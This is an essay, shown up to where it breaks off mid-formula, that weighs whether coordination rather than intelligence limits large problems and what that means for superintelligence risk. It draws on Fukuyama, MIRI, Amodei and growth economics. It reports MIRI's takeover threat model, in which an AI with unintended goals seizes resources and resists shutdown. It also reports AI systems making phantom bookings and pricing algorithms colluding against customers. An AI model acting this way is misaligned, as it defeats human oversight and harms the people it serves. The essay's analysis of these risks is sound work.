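# The argument that coordination, not intelligence, limits large-scale problems, and what it means for superintelligence risk

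## The claim and the picture of superintelligence it answers

People who make forecasts about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, usually predict that it will end poverty, cure diseases and solve other problems that people so far have not, or warn that it could overpower humanity. A common objection is that large problems persist because people cannot agree, trust one another or act together, and that a more intelligent machine would face the same difficulties.

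In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 essay in the magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama described a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that engineers already know what a good city water system looks like, but people in the city stop it from being built. Residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionized workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews tearing up the streets for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor countries also have "water mafias", armed groups that buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama wrote that a superintelligent machine might understand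 all of this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

The example is part of a wider claim about economic growth. AI enthusiasts talk of advanced economies growing by 10, 15 or 20 percent a year, when 2 to 3 percent counts as substantial today. Fukuyama doubts this, arguing that a lack of intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on growth (roughly, the shortage that limits growth most). Humanity already has more collective brainpower than at any earlier time.

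Some of the limits that Fukuyama names are material. The planet does not have the resources to give eight billion people an American standard of living. Designers of physical products have to build things, watch them fail and change the design, and Fukuyama thinks simulation will never replace this process. Both limits would remain even if everyone cooperated perfectly. Global warming, which he also lists as a material limit, is arguably a coordination problem as well. Only the political and social obstacles, the ones in the water example, support the claim that people's failure to act together holds progress back.

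The water example shows that engineering knowledge is not enough. It gives less support to the stronger claim that a superintelligence could do nothing about the politics. Fukuyama writes that what is missing is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X", and an intelligent adviser might supply such a plan, including whose bills to subsidize, what to offer the union, and which streets to dig up first. He gave his reasons for doubting this in an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. Political intelligence, he said, is "completely contextual". A policy that works in China may fail in India, or work in one Indian state and fail in the next, and it would be very hard for a computer to acquire the lived experience that good leaders draw on. He also said that nobody will want to give up power because a machine recommends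 it. This second objection is harder to answer by adding intelligence than the first, which is a prediction about what machines can learn and would be refuted by a good enough machine.

### Intelligence, superintelligence and coordination

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "intelligence". Most people in this debate use the word to mean the ability to work out how to reach goals across many kinds of task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are prominent in warning about superintelligence, define it by what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page accompanying their book on the subject, they compare it to an engine, which is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, whatever it has inside.

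Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, rather than to work out how to achieve them, equates it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had defined intelligence as power. Someone can know how to reach a goal without being able to reach it, like a prisoner who knows exactly how to escape but lacks the key.

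Writers also disagree about whether intelligence includes social skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which a reader quoted in a discussion on the website Boing Boing, covers general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. By that standard, a machine that could design the water system but could not win over the union would not be superintelligent. Patel considers a narrower sense of intelligence, something like skill with abstract concepts and shapes, and observes that "the physicists are not running the world" even though they have the most of it.

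Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The economist Glen Weyl uses the word differently and argues that superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities, the Columbia Data Science Institute reports.) Many forecasters expect AI to reach that level through an "intelligence explosion", a phrase from the mathematician I. J. Good. Each generation of AI would be better than the last at designing its successor, so AI ability would rise rapidly. Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), calls the idea that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated "almost the default story of AI progress".

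Coordination means many parties choosing actions that fit together, which includes agreeing on a plan and keeping to it. The writer Dror Poleg explains it with traffic in *Intelligence is not the bottleneck* (2026). Even if every car drove itself perfectly, reacting instantly and choosing the best possible route, there would still be jams because each car would be serving its own passenger. A car that cuts through a side street might save three minutes but slow down a whole neighborhood. A central system could clear the roads by holding some cars back and sending others the long way round, but the passengers in those cars would have to accept the delay.

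The jam is a coordination failure, meaning an outcome worse for the parties than one they could have reached by acting together. Most of the water example fits this description. If clean water is worth enough to the city, its residents could compensate the workers and shopkeepers for their losses and everyone would still come out ahead. The water mafia fits less well because it profits from the bad system, and a city might have to defeat it rather than make a deal with it.

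### The argument that superintelligence is dangerous

The warning has a more definite structure than the promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued for it longer than almost anyone. MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute posted on its own website and then, in August 2025, on the forum LessWrong, sets out the case in full. Reduced to premises, it runs as follows:

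1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. Once AI matches people across the board, superintelligence is likely to follow quickly.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals. It would keep acting to bring about particular long-term outcomes and would work around whatever stood in the way.
3. If developers use anything like today's methods, those goals will very likely not be the ones they intended.
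4. An AI with such goals would have reason to take control of resources and to stop humans from interfering.
5. Greater intelligence brings greater power, so a superintelligence would be able to do this even if humans resisted.

The conclusion is that building a superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to a takeover, in which AI gains lasting control over humans against their will. MIRI expects human extinction, and its research leadership puts the probability above 90 percent if governments do not step in.

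None of this requires the AI to hate anyone. MIRI's model of goal pursuit is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has no feelings about its opponent and finds another way to win when a player blocks its plan. The claim about wrong goals rests on how developers make AI. They train a neural network until its behavior looks right, rather than writing goals into it, and MIRI argues that behavior in training is a poor guide to what the system will pursue later. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favored humans who passed on their genes but produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, who later invented junk food. The argument for conflict with humans is that more resources help with almost any goal, and that being switched off would prevent the AI from reaching almost all of them.

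People who make the coordination argument can grant all of that. They dispute premise 5, that greater intelligence brings greater power. MIRI has long held that premise. Its older introduction to the field, *Why AI Safety?*, traces humanity's dominance primarily to "our proficiency at reasoning, planning, and doing science". In *The Problem*, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a bare minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI thinks their better technology would let them beat us, just as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

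The modern army in this comparison has better weapons, but it also has a tax system, a supply chain and a chain of command. Someone who thinks power comes from organization will attribute the army's advantage to those.

MIRI describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". If military capacity is part of the definition, premise 5 is nearly true by definition, and the doubt moves back to premise 1. AI companies may well build machines that outdo every scientist, but whether those machines would also outdo every general and party boss is a separate question. Critics who treat these as the same question make their opponents' case easier to defend.

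Premise 1 has its own critics, including people who share MIRI's worry. *The Problem* states that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and computer programming, among other things, and a defender of the piece agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The commenter thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with AIs of roughly human ability before any clearly superintelligent ones. Some of what people could do with those years depends on whether they can act together.

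### From "thinkism" to coordination

The objection is older than the current AI boom, though at first it had little to do with coordination. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early version of it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. Kelly accepted that a smarter-than-human AI could well exist by 2045 or long before, but he said "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

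Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology delivered two days later. He called the mistake behind it "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that curing cancer takes experiments on living things, which can go no faster than cells grow, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Part of the scenario has since come about. Fukuyama counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, among AI's achievements. Kelly could fairly answer that AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

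Nine years later, in *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI takeover and rejected each one. He argued, among other things, that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no single scale, and that none of them can grow without limit. The fifth assumption was that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems, and he answered it by repeating his case against thinkism. In 2008 he had written that computer simulations of atoms and cells need testing at the pace of the real thing. In 2017 he added that simulations run faster than their subjects only because they leave something out.

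MIRI's *The Problem* answers this sort of argument. It accepts that testing slows technology down, but says that a fast enough thinker would plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and so would need very few. The thinker would also favor very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. This is a reasonable reply to Kelly, who names experiments and calendar time as the limits. Neither the reply nor Kelly's case against thinkism addresses unions or finance ministers.

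Fukuyama's essay kept Kelly's point about prototypes and added politics. In 2026, Poleg dropped the material limits and rested the whole case on coordination, trust, legitimacy, incentives and consent. Poleg argues that in many cases people already know how to reduce traffic, build more housing and improve public health, and that "the scarce resource is consensus". Patel extended the argument to power the same year.

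### The promise and the threat

Writers often discuss the promise and the threat of AI together. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2026), writes that AI could end material scarcity if people use it well and make the human race obsolete if they use it badly. Critics tend to answer both at once, as Kelly did in 2017 when he treated "superintelligence can solve most of our problems" as one of the assumptions behind the fear of a takeover. But the fear does not depend on that assumption. None of MIRI's five premises requires an AI to cure cancer or bring water to a city. A reader on Boing Boing made much the same complaint about Kelly's essay, that everything in it could be true and AI could still be exceedingly dangerous.

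An argument that superintelligence won't deliver its promised benefits is therefore not yet an argument that it isn't dangerous. Anyone who wants to build the water system, human or machine, needs residents to pay, workers to cooperate and a minister to sign, but someone who wants to cut off the city's water needs none of them to agree. To extend the objection from the benefits to the danger, a critic has to add the premise that taking power from people also depends on getting a great many of them to go along with it. That premise may be true, but the water example doesn't support it.

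Fukuyama doubts AI's promise but fears its threat, and these views do not contradict each other. Four months before the essay on water, he wrote *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), which RealClearBooks excerpted, about the "real dangers" he had come to see in AI. The malign uses he listed there included devastating cyberattacks on basic infrastructure. Persuasion introduced the podcast episode based on that essay, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, as a discussion of AI's "existential threat to humanity".

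Patel comes closest to supplying the missing premise. He argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. His power has little to do with how well his brain works in isolation. Getting better at coding therefore doesn't bring an AI much closer to ruling anyone. But Patel does not conclude that people are safe. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, and he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

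A reader who replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum thought even this was too reassuring. The reader argued that humans need authority because the abilities a large project requires are spread across many people, and someone has to bring them together. An AI, in the reader's view, could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that already share a goal. Poleg, who has no interest in defending the takeover story, makes a similar point in passing when he says that AI's real advantage may turn out to be its ability to "coordinate, persuade, monitor, and enforce behavior" on a scale that no human institution has managed.

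## What it means for a constraint to be binding

When Fukuyama writes that a lack of intelligence is not the binding constraint on growth, he is using a term that development economists have defined fairly precisely. The standard source is *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005), which discusses countries whose governments had worked through long lists of recommended reforms and still had little growth. Because a government has limited political capital, the paper recommends using it on whatever is holding growth back most.

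The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would add to the result, and it measures how tightly the limit on that input binds. Hausmann and colleagues apply the idea to distortions. A distortion is anything that makes an activity's value to the person doing it differ from its value to society, such as a tax or a benefit that spills over to the neighbors. Each distortion has a multiplier, λ, which is the gain in welfare from reducing it slightly, leaving aside the effects on other activities. If λ is zero, the constraint doesn't bind. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ.

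The constraint that looks worst is often not the binding one. If a country taxes foreign borrowing heavily but its firms have no projects to borrow for, abolishing the tax will do almost nothing. Similarly, a city can have appalling politics without politics being the main limit on its water supply. To find the main limit, one has to compare how much more water a small improvement in the politics, the engineering or the budget would bring. Fukuyama is probably right that better engineering would add little. But the finance minister in his example can't raise taxes, so the city may just be short of money.

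### Testing for a binding constraint

Economists can't observe λ directly, so they look for symptoms. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* describes four principles of "differential diagnosis" that Harvard's Growth Lab applies. Economists using them check whether people pay a high price for the scarce thing, whether results change when its supply changes, whether people try to get around the shortage, and whether those who need little of it do better than those who need a lot. The 2005 paper already has an example of each.

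A high price can indicate that a shortage is a binding constraint. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and had poorly schooled workforces. But Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30 percent in 1998, and its educated workers earned about the highest returns to schooling in Latin America. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 countries in the region, and its returns to schooling were below average. Savings, and perhaps education, were therefore binding constraints in Brazil, while more of either would not have helped El Salvador much.

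If coordination is the scarce input, people should pay a lot for negotiators and managers who can get others to agree, and less for another expert who knows what ought to happen. This is harder to check than an interest rate. A city can hire a mediator, but it can't buy its residents' trust. And in a collective action problem, where each party gains by leaving the effort to others, perhaps nobody will pay for an agreement that would benefit everyone. Coordination could therefore be severely scarce even when its price is low.

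The test of response avoids this difficulty. Brazil grew when foreign credit was easy and slowed when it tightened. In El Salvador, investment did not rise when emigrants began sending home far more money. To test coordination this way, one would look for times when people's ability to act together changed but their knowledge did not, such as when a treaty was signed or a coalition collapsed, and see whether the result changed too. One can also test intelligence this way. Standard growth models predict that more researchers will bring more growth, but *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, finds a "puzzling disconnect", since the world has already added a great many researchers without the growth the models predict. That counts in the critics' favor, though it would also happen if new ideas had become harder to find.

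The Dominican Republic shows both how people work around a shortage and how those who need little of the scarce thing can succeed. Its institutions were weak, and its reforms in the early 1990s were modest. But resort owners hired their own guards and built their own infrastructure, export factories operated under special rules, and the country grew fast for about a decade. If coordination is scarce, we should see households digging private wells and firms buying generators to avoid depending on a shared system. The customers of Fukuyama's water mafias do something like this, at a very high price. We should also see technologies that one person can adopt alone spreading faster than those that need a joint decision. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is an optimist about AI, but he offers evidence for the critics' side in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the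 good that AI could do. He observes that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa through the market, while the technologies that society really holds back, like nuclear power, tend to be matters of collective political choice.

The diagnosis of El Salvador, one of the founding examples of the method, is more awkward for the critics because the scarce input looks a good deal like intelligence. Hausmann and colleagues considered the usual explanations for slow growth, including taxes, corruption, unstable finances and bad roads, and concluded that none of them accounted for El Salvador's. The country ranked above Brazil on most measures of institutional quality but had less than half its income per person. It lacked ideas for profitable things to produce. The cotton industry had gone, coffee was in crisis, and only export factories, worth about 3 percent of GDP, had replaced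 them.

A coordination problem lies behind it, however. An entrepreneur pays to find out whether a new crop will grow in the hills, and if it does, the neighbors copy the idea for free. Nobody could patent the planting of coffee in Central America. If the main expense is being the first to plant a crop, rather than thinking of it, a machine that proposed a thousand promising crops would help El Salvador much less.

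### Two inputs and one result

Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that solving a problem takes intelligence, I, and coordination, C, and that the result, Y, is

Y = (0.5 I^r + 0.5 C^r)^(1/r)

The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is 1/(1 − r). When r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the inputs are poor substitutes. When r = 0.5, the elasticity is 2 and plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

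Suppose I and C both start at 1, their present levels, so Y is also 1. A small increase in either input then raises Y by half as much, so the two shadow prices are equal and neither input is more binding than the other. Now suppose superintelligence raises I to 1,000.

| I | C | Y if r = −1 | Y if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.0 | 273 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 11 | 289 |

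When the inputs are poor substitutes, a thousandfold rise in intelligence only doubles the result, and no further rise could take it past 2. Doubling coordination at that point would nearly double the result again. After the rise in intelligence, the shadow price of coordination is about a million times that of intelligence, although the two were equal at the start. If the inputs are poor substitutes and coordination stays fixed, enough intelligence will make coordination the tightest constraint, so a critic doesn't have to prove that it already is.

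When they are good substitutes, intelligence alone lifts the result to about 266, and doubling coordination adds less than 3 percent.

Under the last row's assumption, coordination grows weakly with intelligence (C = I^0.25) instead of staying fixed, so a thousandfold rise in intelligence raises coordination a bit more than fivefold. Even with r = −1, Y now reaches about 11 and no longer has a ceiling. Progress is still slow, because each further doubling of Y takes about sixteen times as much intelligence.

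Fukuyama and Poleg in effect assume that r is negative and that C hardly responds to I. Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the world has to reject at least one of these assumptions. They could argue that a clever enough machine can do without cooperation, for instance by laying the pipes itself instead of bargaining with the union, which amounts to a higher r. Or they could argue that it produces cooperation by finding deals that people accept, which makes C rise with I. We have to learn from experiments and history, not from the algebra, whether more intelligence brings more coordination. The inputs also have no natural units. Nobody knows what it would mean to be a thousand times as intelligent as humanity, so the numbers illustrate how the argument works but are no use as a forecast.

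### Weak links in economic growth

Economists who study AI and growth have built the pessimistic case into their models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat total output as a combination of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, with an elasticity of substitution below one. They call this a "weak link" production function. They draw on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slow-growing services rises. In the end, they write, growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

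*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the economy can produce an infinite amount of every task except one. Total output would then equal the output of that one task. The paper sets the elasticity of substitution among tasks at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in the example with r = −1. With an elasticity of 0.3 in the two-input formula, unlimited intelligence would raise the result by only about 35 percent.

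Their evidence for so low a figure is partly indirect. Other economists have estimated how well capital substitutes for labor and mostly found values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity among tasks must be lower still. They also report that a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. The share fell because computing became so cheap, as one would expect of an input that is abundant and hard to substitute for others. This is the same kind of price test that Hausmann and colleagues ran on savings in Brazil, and it is the closest thing to a measurement of what happens when one kind of cognitive work becomes nearly free.

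Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

Critics of the model mostly dispute its assumptions about tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti treat the set of necessary tasks as fixed, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. If an economy can drop a slow task or get the same result another way, that task no longer limits growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and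 AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

The models give reasons to think that scarce inputs hold back abundant ones, but they don't show that coordination is the scarce input. A weak link in these models is any task that people still do and improve at slowly, such as negotiating with a union or repairing a roof. If AI learned to negotiate well and people accepted it as a negotiator, negotiation would no longer be a weak link. A critic who cites weak links to argue that coordination is the limit still has to show that agreement and trust will be among the last things machines can supply.

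### An optimist's list of limits

Amodei accepts much of this framework. He writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence", which is the same concept as a shadow price.

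He names five things that could limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed, as Kelly argued in 2008.
- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei gives particle physics as the example.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
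- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Only the human constraints have much to do with coordination. Amodei's forecasts vary with the constraint. In biology, he expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions hinder it and governments may not want an AI's advice. Even there, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth. He notes that several East Asian economies grew about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century, after human planners made a few important decisions well.

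He disagrees with the critics about the long run. He thinks the other factors hold intelligence back severely in the short run, but that intelligence eventually "routes around" many of them. Malaria is his best example. Treating it means reaching patients again every time they catch it, which takes a large and well-run campaign. A vaccine that works after one dose would need much less organization, and altering the mosquitoes so that they can't carry the disease might take only a few centralized actions, though somebody would still have to permit their release. Both would reduce the amount of cooperation the problem requires without making anyone better at cooperating. The two-input formula leaves out this possibility because it gives coordination a fixed weight of one half.

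Some readers thought Amodei had conceded too much. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one of them asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or circumvent most of the bottlenecks. The question is fair, but being unsure that a bottleneck will hold doesn't mean we know it will give way.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's phrase into a formula for the speed of research. The speed depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Small improvements in AI speed up research in proportion to AI's share of the budget, and that share falls as AI gets better, so the payoff shrinks. Covering more tasks matters far more than getting better at the same ones. Suppose the bottlenecks are as strong as in the example with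 r = −1, and AI starts out costing the same as a researcher for the same work. An AI that became unboundedly good at half of the tasks would make research four times as fast, and one that became unboundedly good at nine tasks in ten would make it a hundred times as fast.

In the two-input example, where C could not be increased, unlimited intelligence only doubled the result. In Jones's laboratory, the money saved on automated tasks pays for more people to do the rest, which doubles the gain again. A city might be able to improve coordination somewhat in the same way, for example by sending its spare engineers to talk to shopkeepers about the roadworks, but it is less clear that any number of engineers could make residents trust the water authority.

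### Three common mistakes

An input can have a smaller shadow price than another and still be worth having, though people often talk as if a binding constraint were the only one. Uncaged Minds' *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, a popular essay, names coordination, incentives and power among the real bottlenecks and concludes that "you don't break them with IQ". But the two-input formula is symmetrical, so with r = −1, raising coordination to 1,000 while intelligence stays at 1 also lifts the result only to about 2. If humanity were perfectly united but knew no more than it does today, its ignorance would soon limit what it could do.

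The essay makes a better point about intelligence in an institution that resists change. In its example, a large bureaucracy receives a brilliant planning system and uses it to make better slides defending what it was already going to do. More intelligence may do harm in this case, a possibility the formula doesn't allow for. Hausmann and colleagues describe something similar in Brazil. Lower taxes would have made investment more attractive, but Brazil already had more investment projects than savings to pay for them, and a tax cut could have reduced public savings and pushed interest rates up further.

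A binding constraint need not be permanent. The Dominican Republic got around its weak institutions for a decade, but its banks grew beyond what its regulators could supervise. When tourism stopped suddenly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a fraud in the banking system came to light. The rescue added bank losses worth more than 20 percent of GDP to the public debt. The workaround had produced real growth, which raised the cost of the old weakness. Both sides can use this case, because clever people did find a way past a coordination problem, but the problem later came back.

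Over longer periods, most economic growth has come from removing bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved at their actual rates, the country would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure is open to some doubt.

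Different problems can have different binding constraints, and overlooking this is the most damaging mistake for the argument about superintelligence. Uncaged Minds puts clean energy, pandemics, obesity and education on one list of things we already know how to fix. But on Amodei's account of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, the missing input was insight, not political support. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system it comes from, and it took about another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes. Finding what limits progress on a large problem therefore requires diagnosing that problem separately, as Hausmann and colleagues did with countries.

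The constraint also depends on what someone is trying to achieve. Hausmann and colleagues define λ by the gain in human welfare, and someone who wants to do damage faces different shortages. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. For example, a bad actor could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the earlier case where I = C = 1 and r = −1, an attacker who destroys 99 percent of a society's coordination reduces the result by 98 percent, however much intelligence remains. If the inputs were good substitutes, it would fall by 70 percent. So if critics are right that everything depends on coordination, a society has more to lose from an AI that can disrupt it. In a related point, Amodei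 counts laws and consent as limits on AI because a well-behaved AI would respect them, and adds that with any other kind "we're back to talking about risks".

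## Kinds of coordination failure and what intelligence can do about each

People fail to act together for different reasons, and a single number for coordination, like the C in the two-input formula, doesn't distinguish between them. The people in Fukuyama's city may be waiting for others to move first, hoping others will pay, hiding what a deal is worth to them, doubting that the other side will keep its word, or wanting different things. A much cleverer adviser could help a lot with some of these obstacles but very little with others.

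### Waiting for everyone else to move

In an assurance problem, everyone gains if they all move together, but anyone who moves alone loses. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives the example of Craigslist, a classified ads site where buyers and sellers can't rate each other. A rival site with ratings might suit everyone better, but the first person to switch would find nobody there to trade with.

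Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from staying on the old site, 4 if they both switch, and 0 from switching alone. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Seller stays | Seller switches |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Buyer switches | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both stay, neither gains by changing alone, and the same is true if both switch. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, and people can get stuck in the worse one. Switching is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 75 percent sure that the other will switch too. If ten people all have to switch, each needs to be about 97 percent sure of every one of the others, and with a hundred people the figure rises to 99.7 percent.

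Clever advice helps most with pure assurance problems. In these, nobody gains by lying about their plans, so people can believe what others say they will do. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) thinks it farfetched that a small number of states would fail to solve such a problem, since they could just talk. For a large crowd, an adviser could collect pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed, or start with a group small enough to move together. According to Yudkowsky, Craigslist started this way, by first bringing together buyers and sellers in San Francisco.

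Sometimes people fail to coordinate because talking about it is dangerous. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, and they could end it by all stopping at once, but whoever suggests this first will be killed. A clever citizen would have to find out in secret who else was willing to stop.

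### Leaving the effort to others

In a collective action problem, each party does better by leaving the effort to others, so being sure of what the others will do doesn't help. Alexander's example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. With all of them polluting, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. A single owner's monthly profit is then:

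| | Owner runs a filter | Owner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All the other farms run filters | $700 | $999 |
| None of the other farms do | −$299 | $0 |

The owner is $299 better off without the filter in both cases. If all the owners go without filters, each one's profit falls from $700 to nothing.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups find such problems harder than small ones. Each filter produces $1,000 a month in benefits, but the owner of a single farm receives only $1 of that. If three companies of equal size owned all the farms, each would get back about $333 for every $300 filter and would install them without any agreement. With four companies, each would get back only $250 and would leave the filters off. Olson also thought that large groups mostly succeed by rewarding contributors or punishing shirkers individually. His theory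 fits Fukuyama's city, where the water workers have a union but no organization represents the many residents who would each gain a little from better pipes.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known pessimistic case in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herders who share an open pasture each get the full value of an extra animal but bear only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin anticipated today's critics by arguing that this problem has no technical solution, meaning that better science can't solve it without a change in people's values or rules. He proposed private ownership and coercion that the people affected had agreed to.

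The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities had found other remedies. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots each September for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Whoever was due at a good spot had a strong reason to guard it, so enforcement took almost no extra work. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that the users help to make, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. She also described fisheries and irrigation projects where the users failed to solve their shared problems.

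Her evidence supports both sides. The villagers of Törbel didn't need brilliant scientists, which suggests that they didn't lack brainpower. But the Alanya fishers had to invent their rotation, which took more than a decade of trial and error. A clever adviser might have thought of it sooner, but would still have needed the fishers' knowledge of their waters and their willingness to follow the scheme.

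It also matters whom the adviser works for. An adviser to the whole lake would design inspections and fines, while an adviser to one fish farm would recommend turning off the filter and perhaps explain how to avoid getting caught. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI reservation systems competing for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure seats for its own users, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Although every system does its own job flawlessly, hundreds of people can't get a table while restaurants that are officially full have empty ones. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that more capable systems may make shared-resource problems worse because they exploit opportunities faster.

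The restaurant story is invented, but they also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. The algorithms cooperated at the customers' expense, which counts against any general rule that clever participants can't solve collective action problems among themselves.

People are also less selfish than the fish farmers. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent would make a large difference. A few owners who run filters on principle would not clean the lake, but they might be willing to report those who don't run them, a job that often nobody wants to take on.

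### Hiding what a deal is worth

Two parties may fail to make a deal that could benefit both, even if they could enforce it, because each knows something the other doesn't. The union in Fukuyama's city has a reason to exaggerate the smallest payment its members would accept for losing their jobs, and the city has a reason to understate the most it could pay.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some loss from this is unavoidable. In their model, one person owns an object that another might buy. Each knows what the object is worth to them but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. The two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and every value within each range has some chance of occurring. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

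- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each person acts in their own interest, given what they know.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The standard example takes both values to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the object changes hands whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least d, the expected gain from trade is

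1/6 − d²/2 + d³/3

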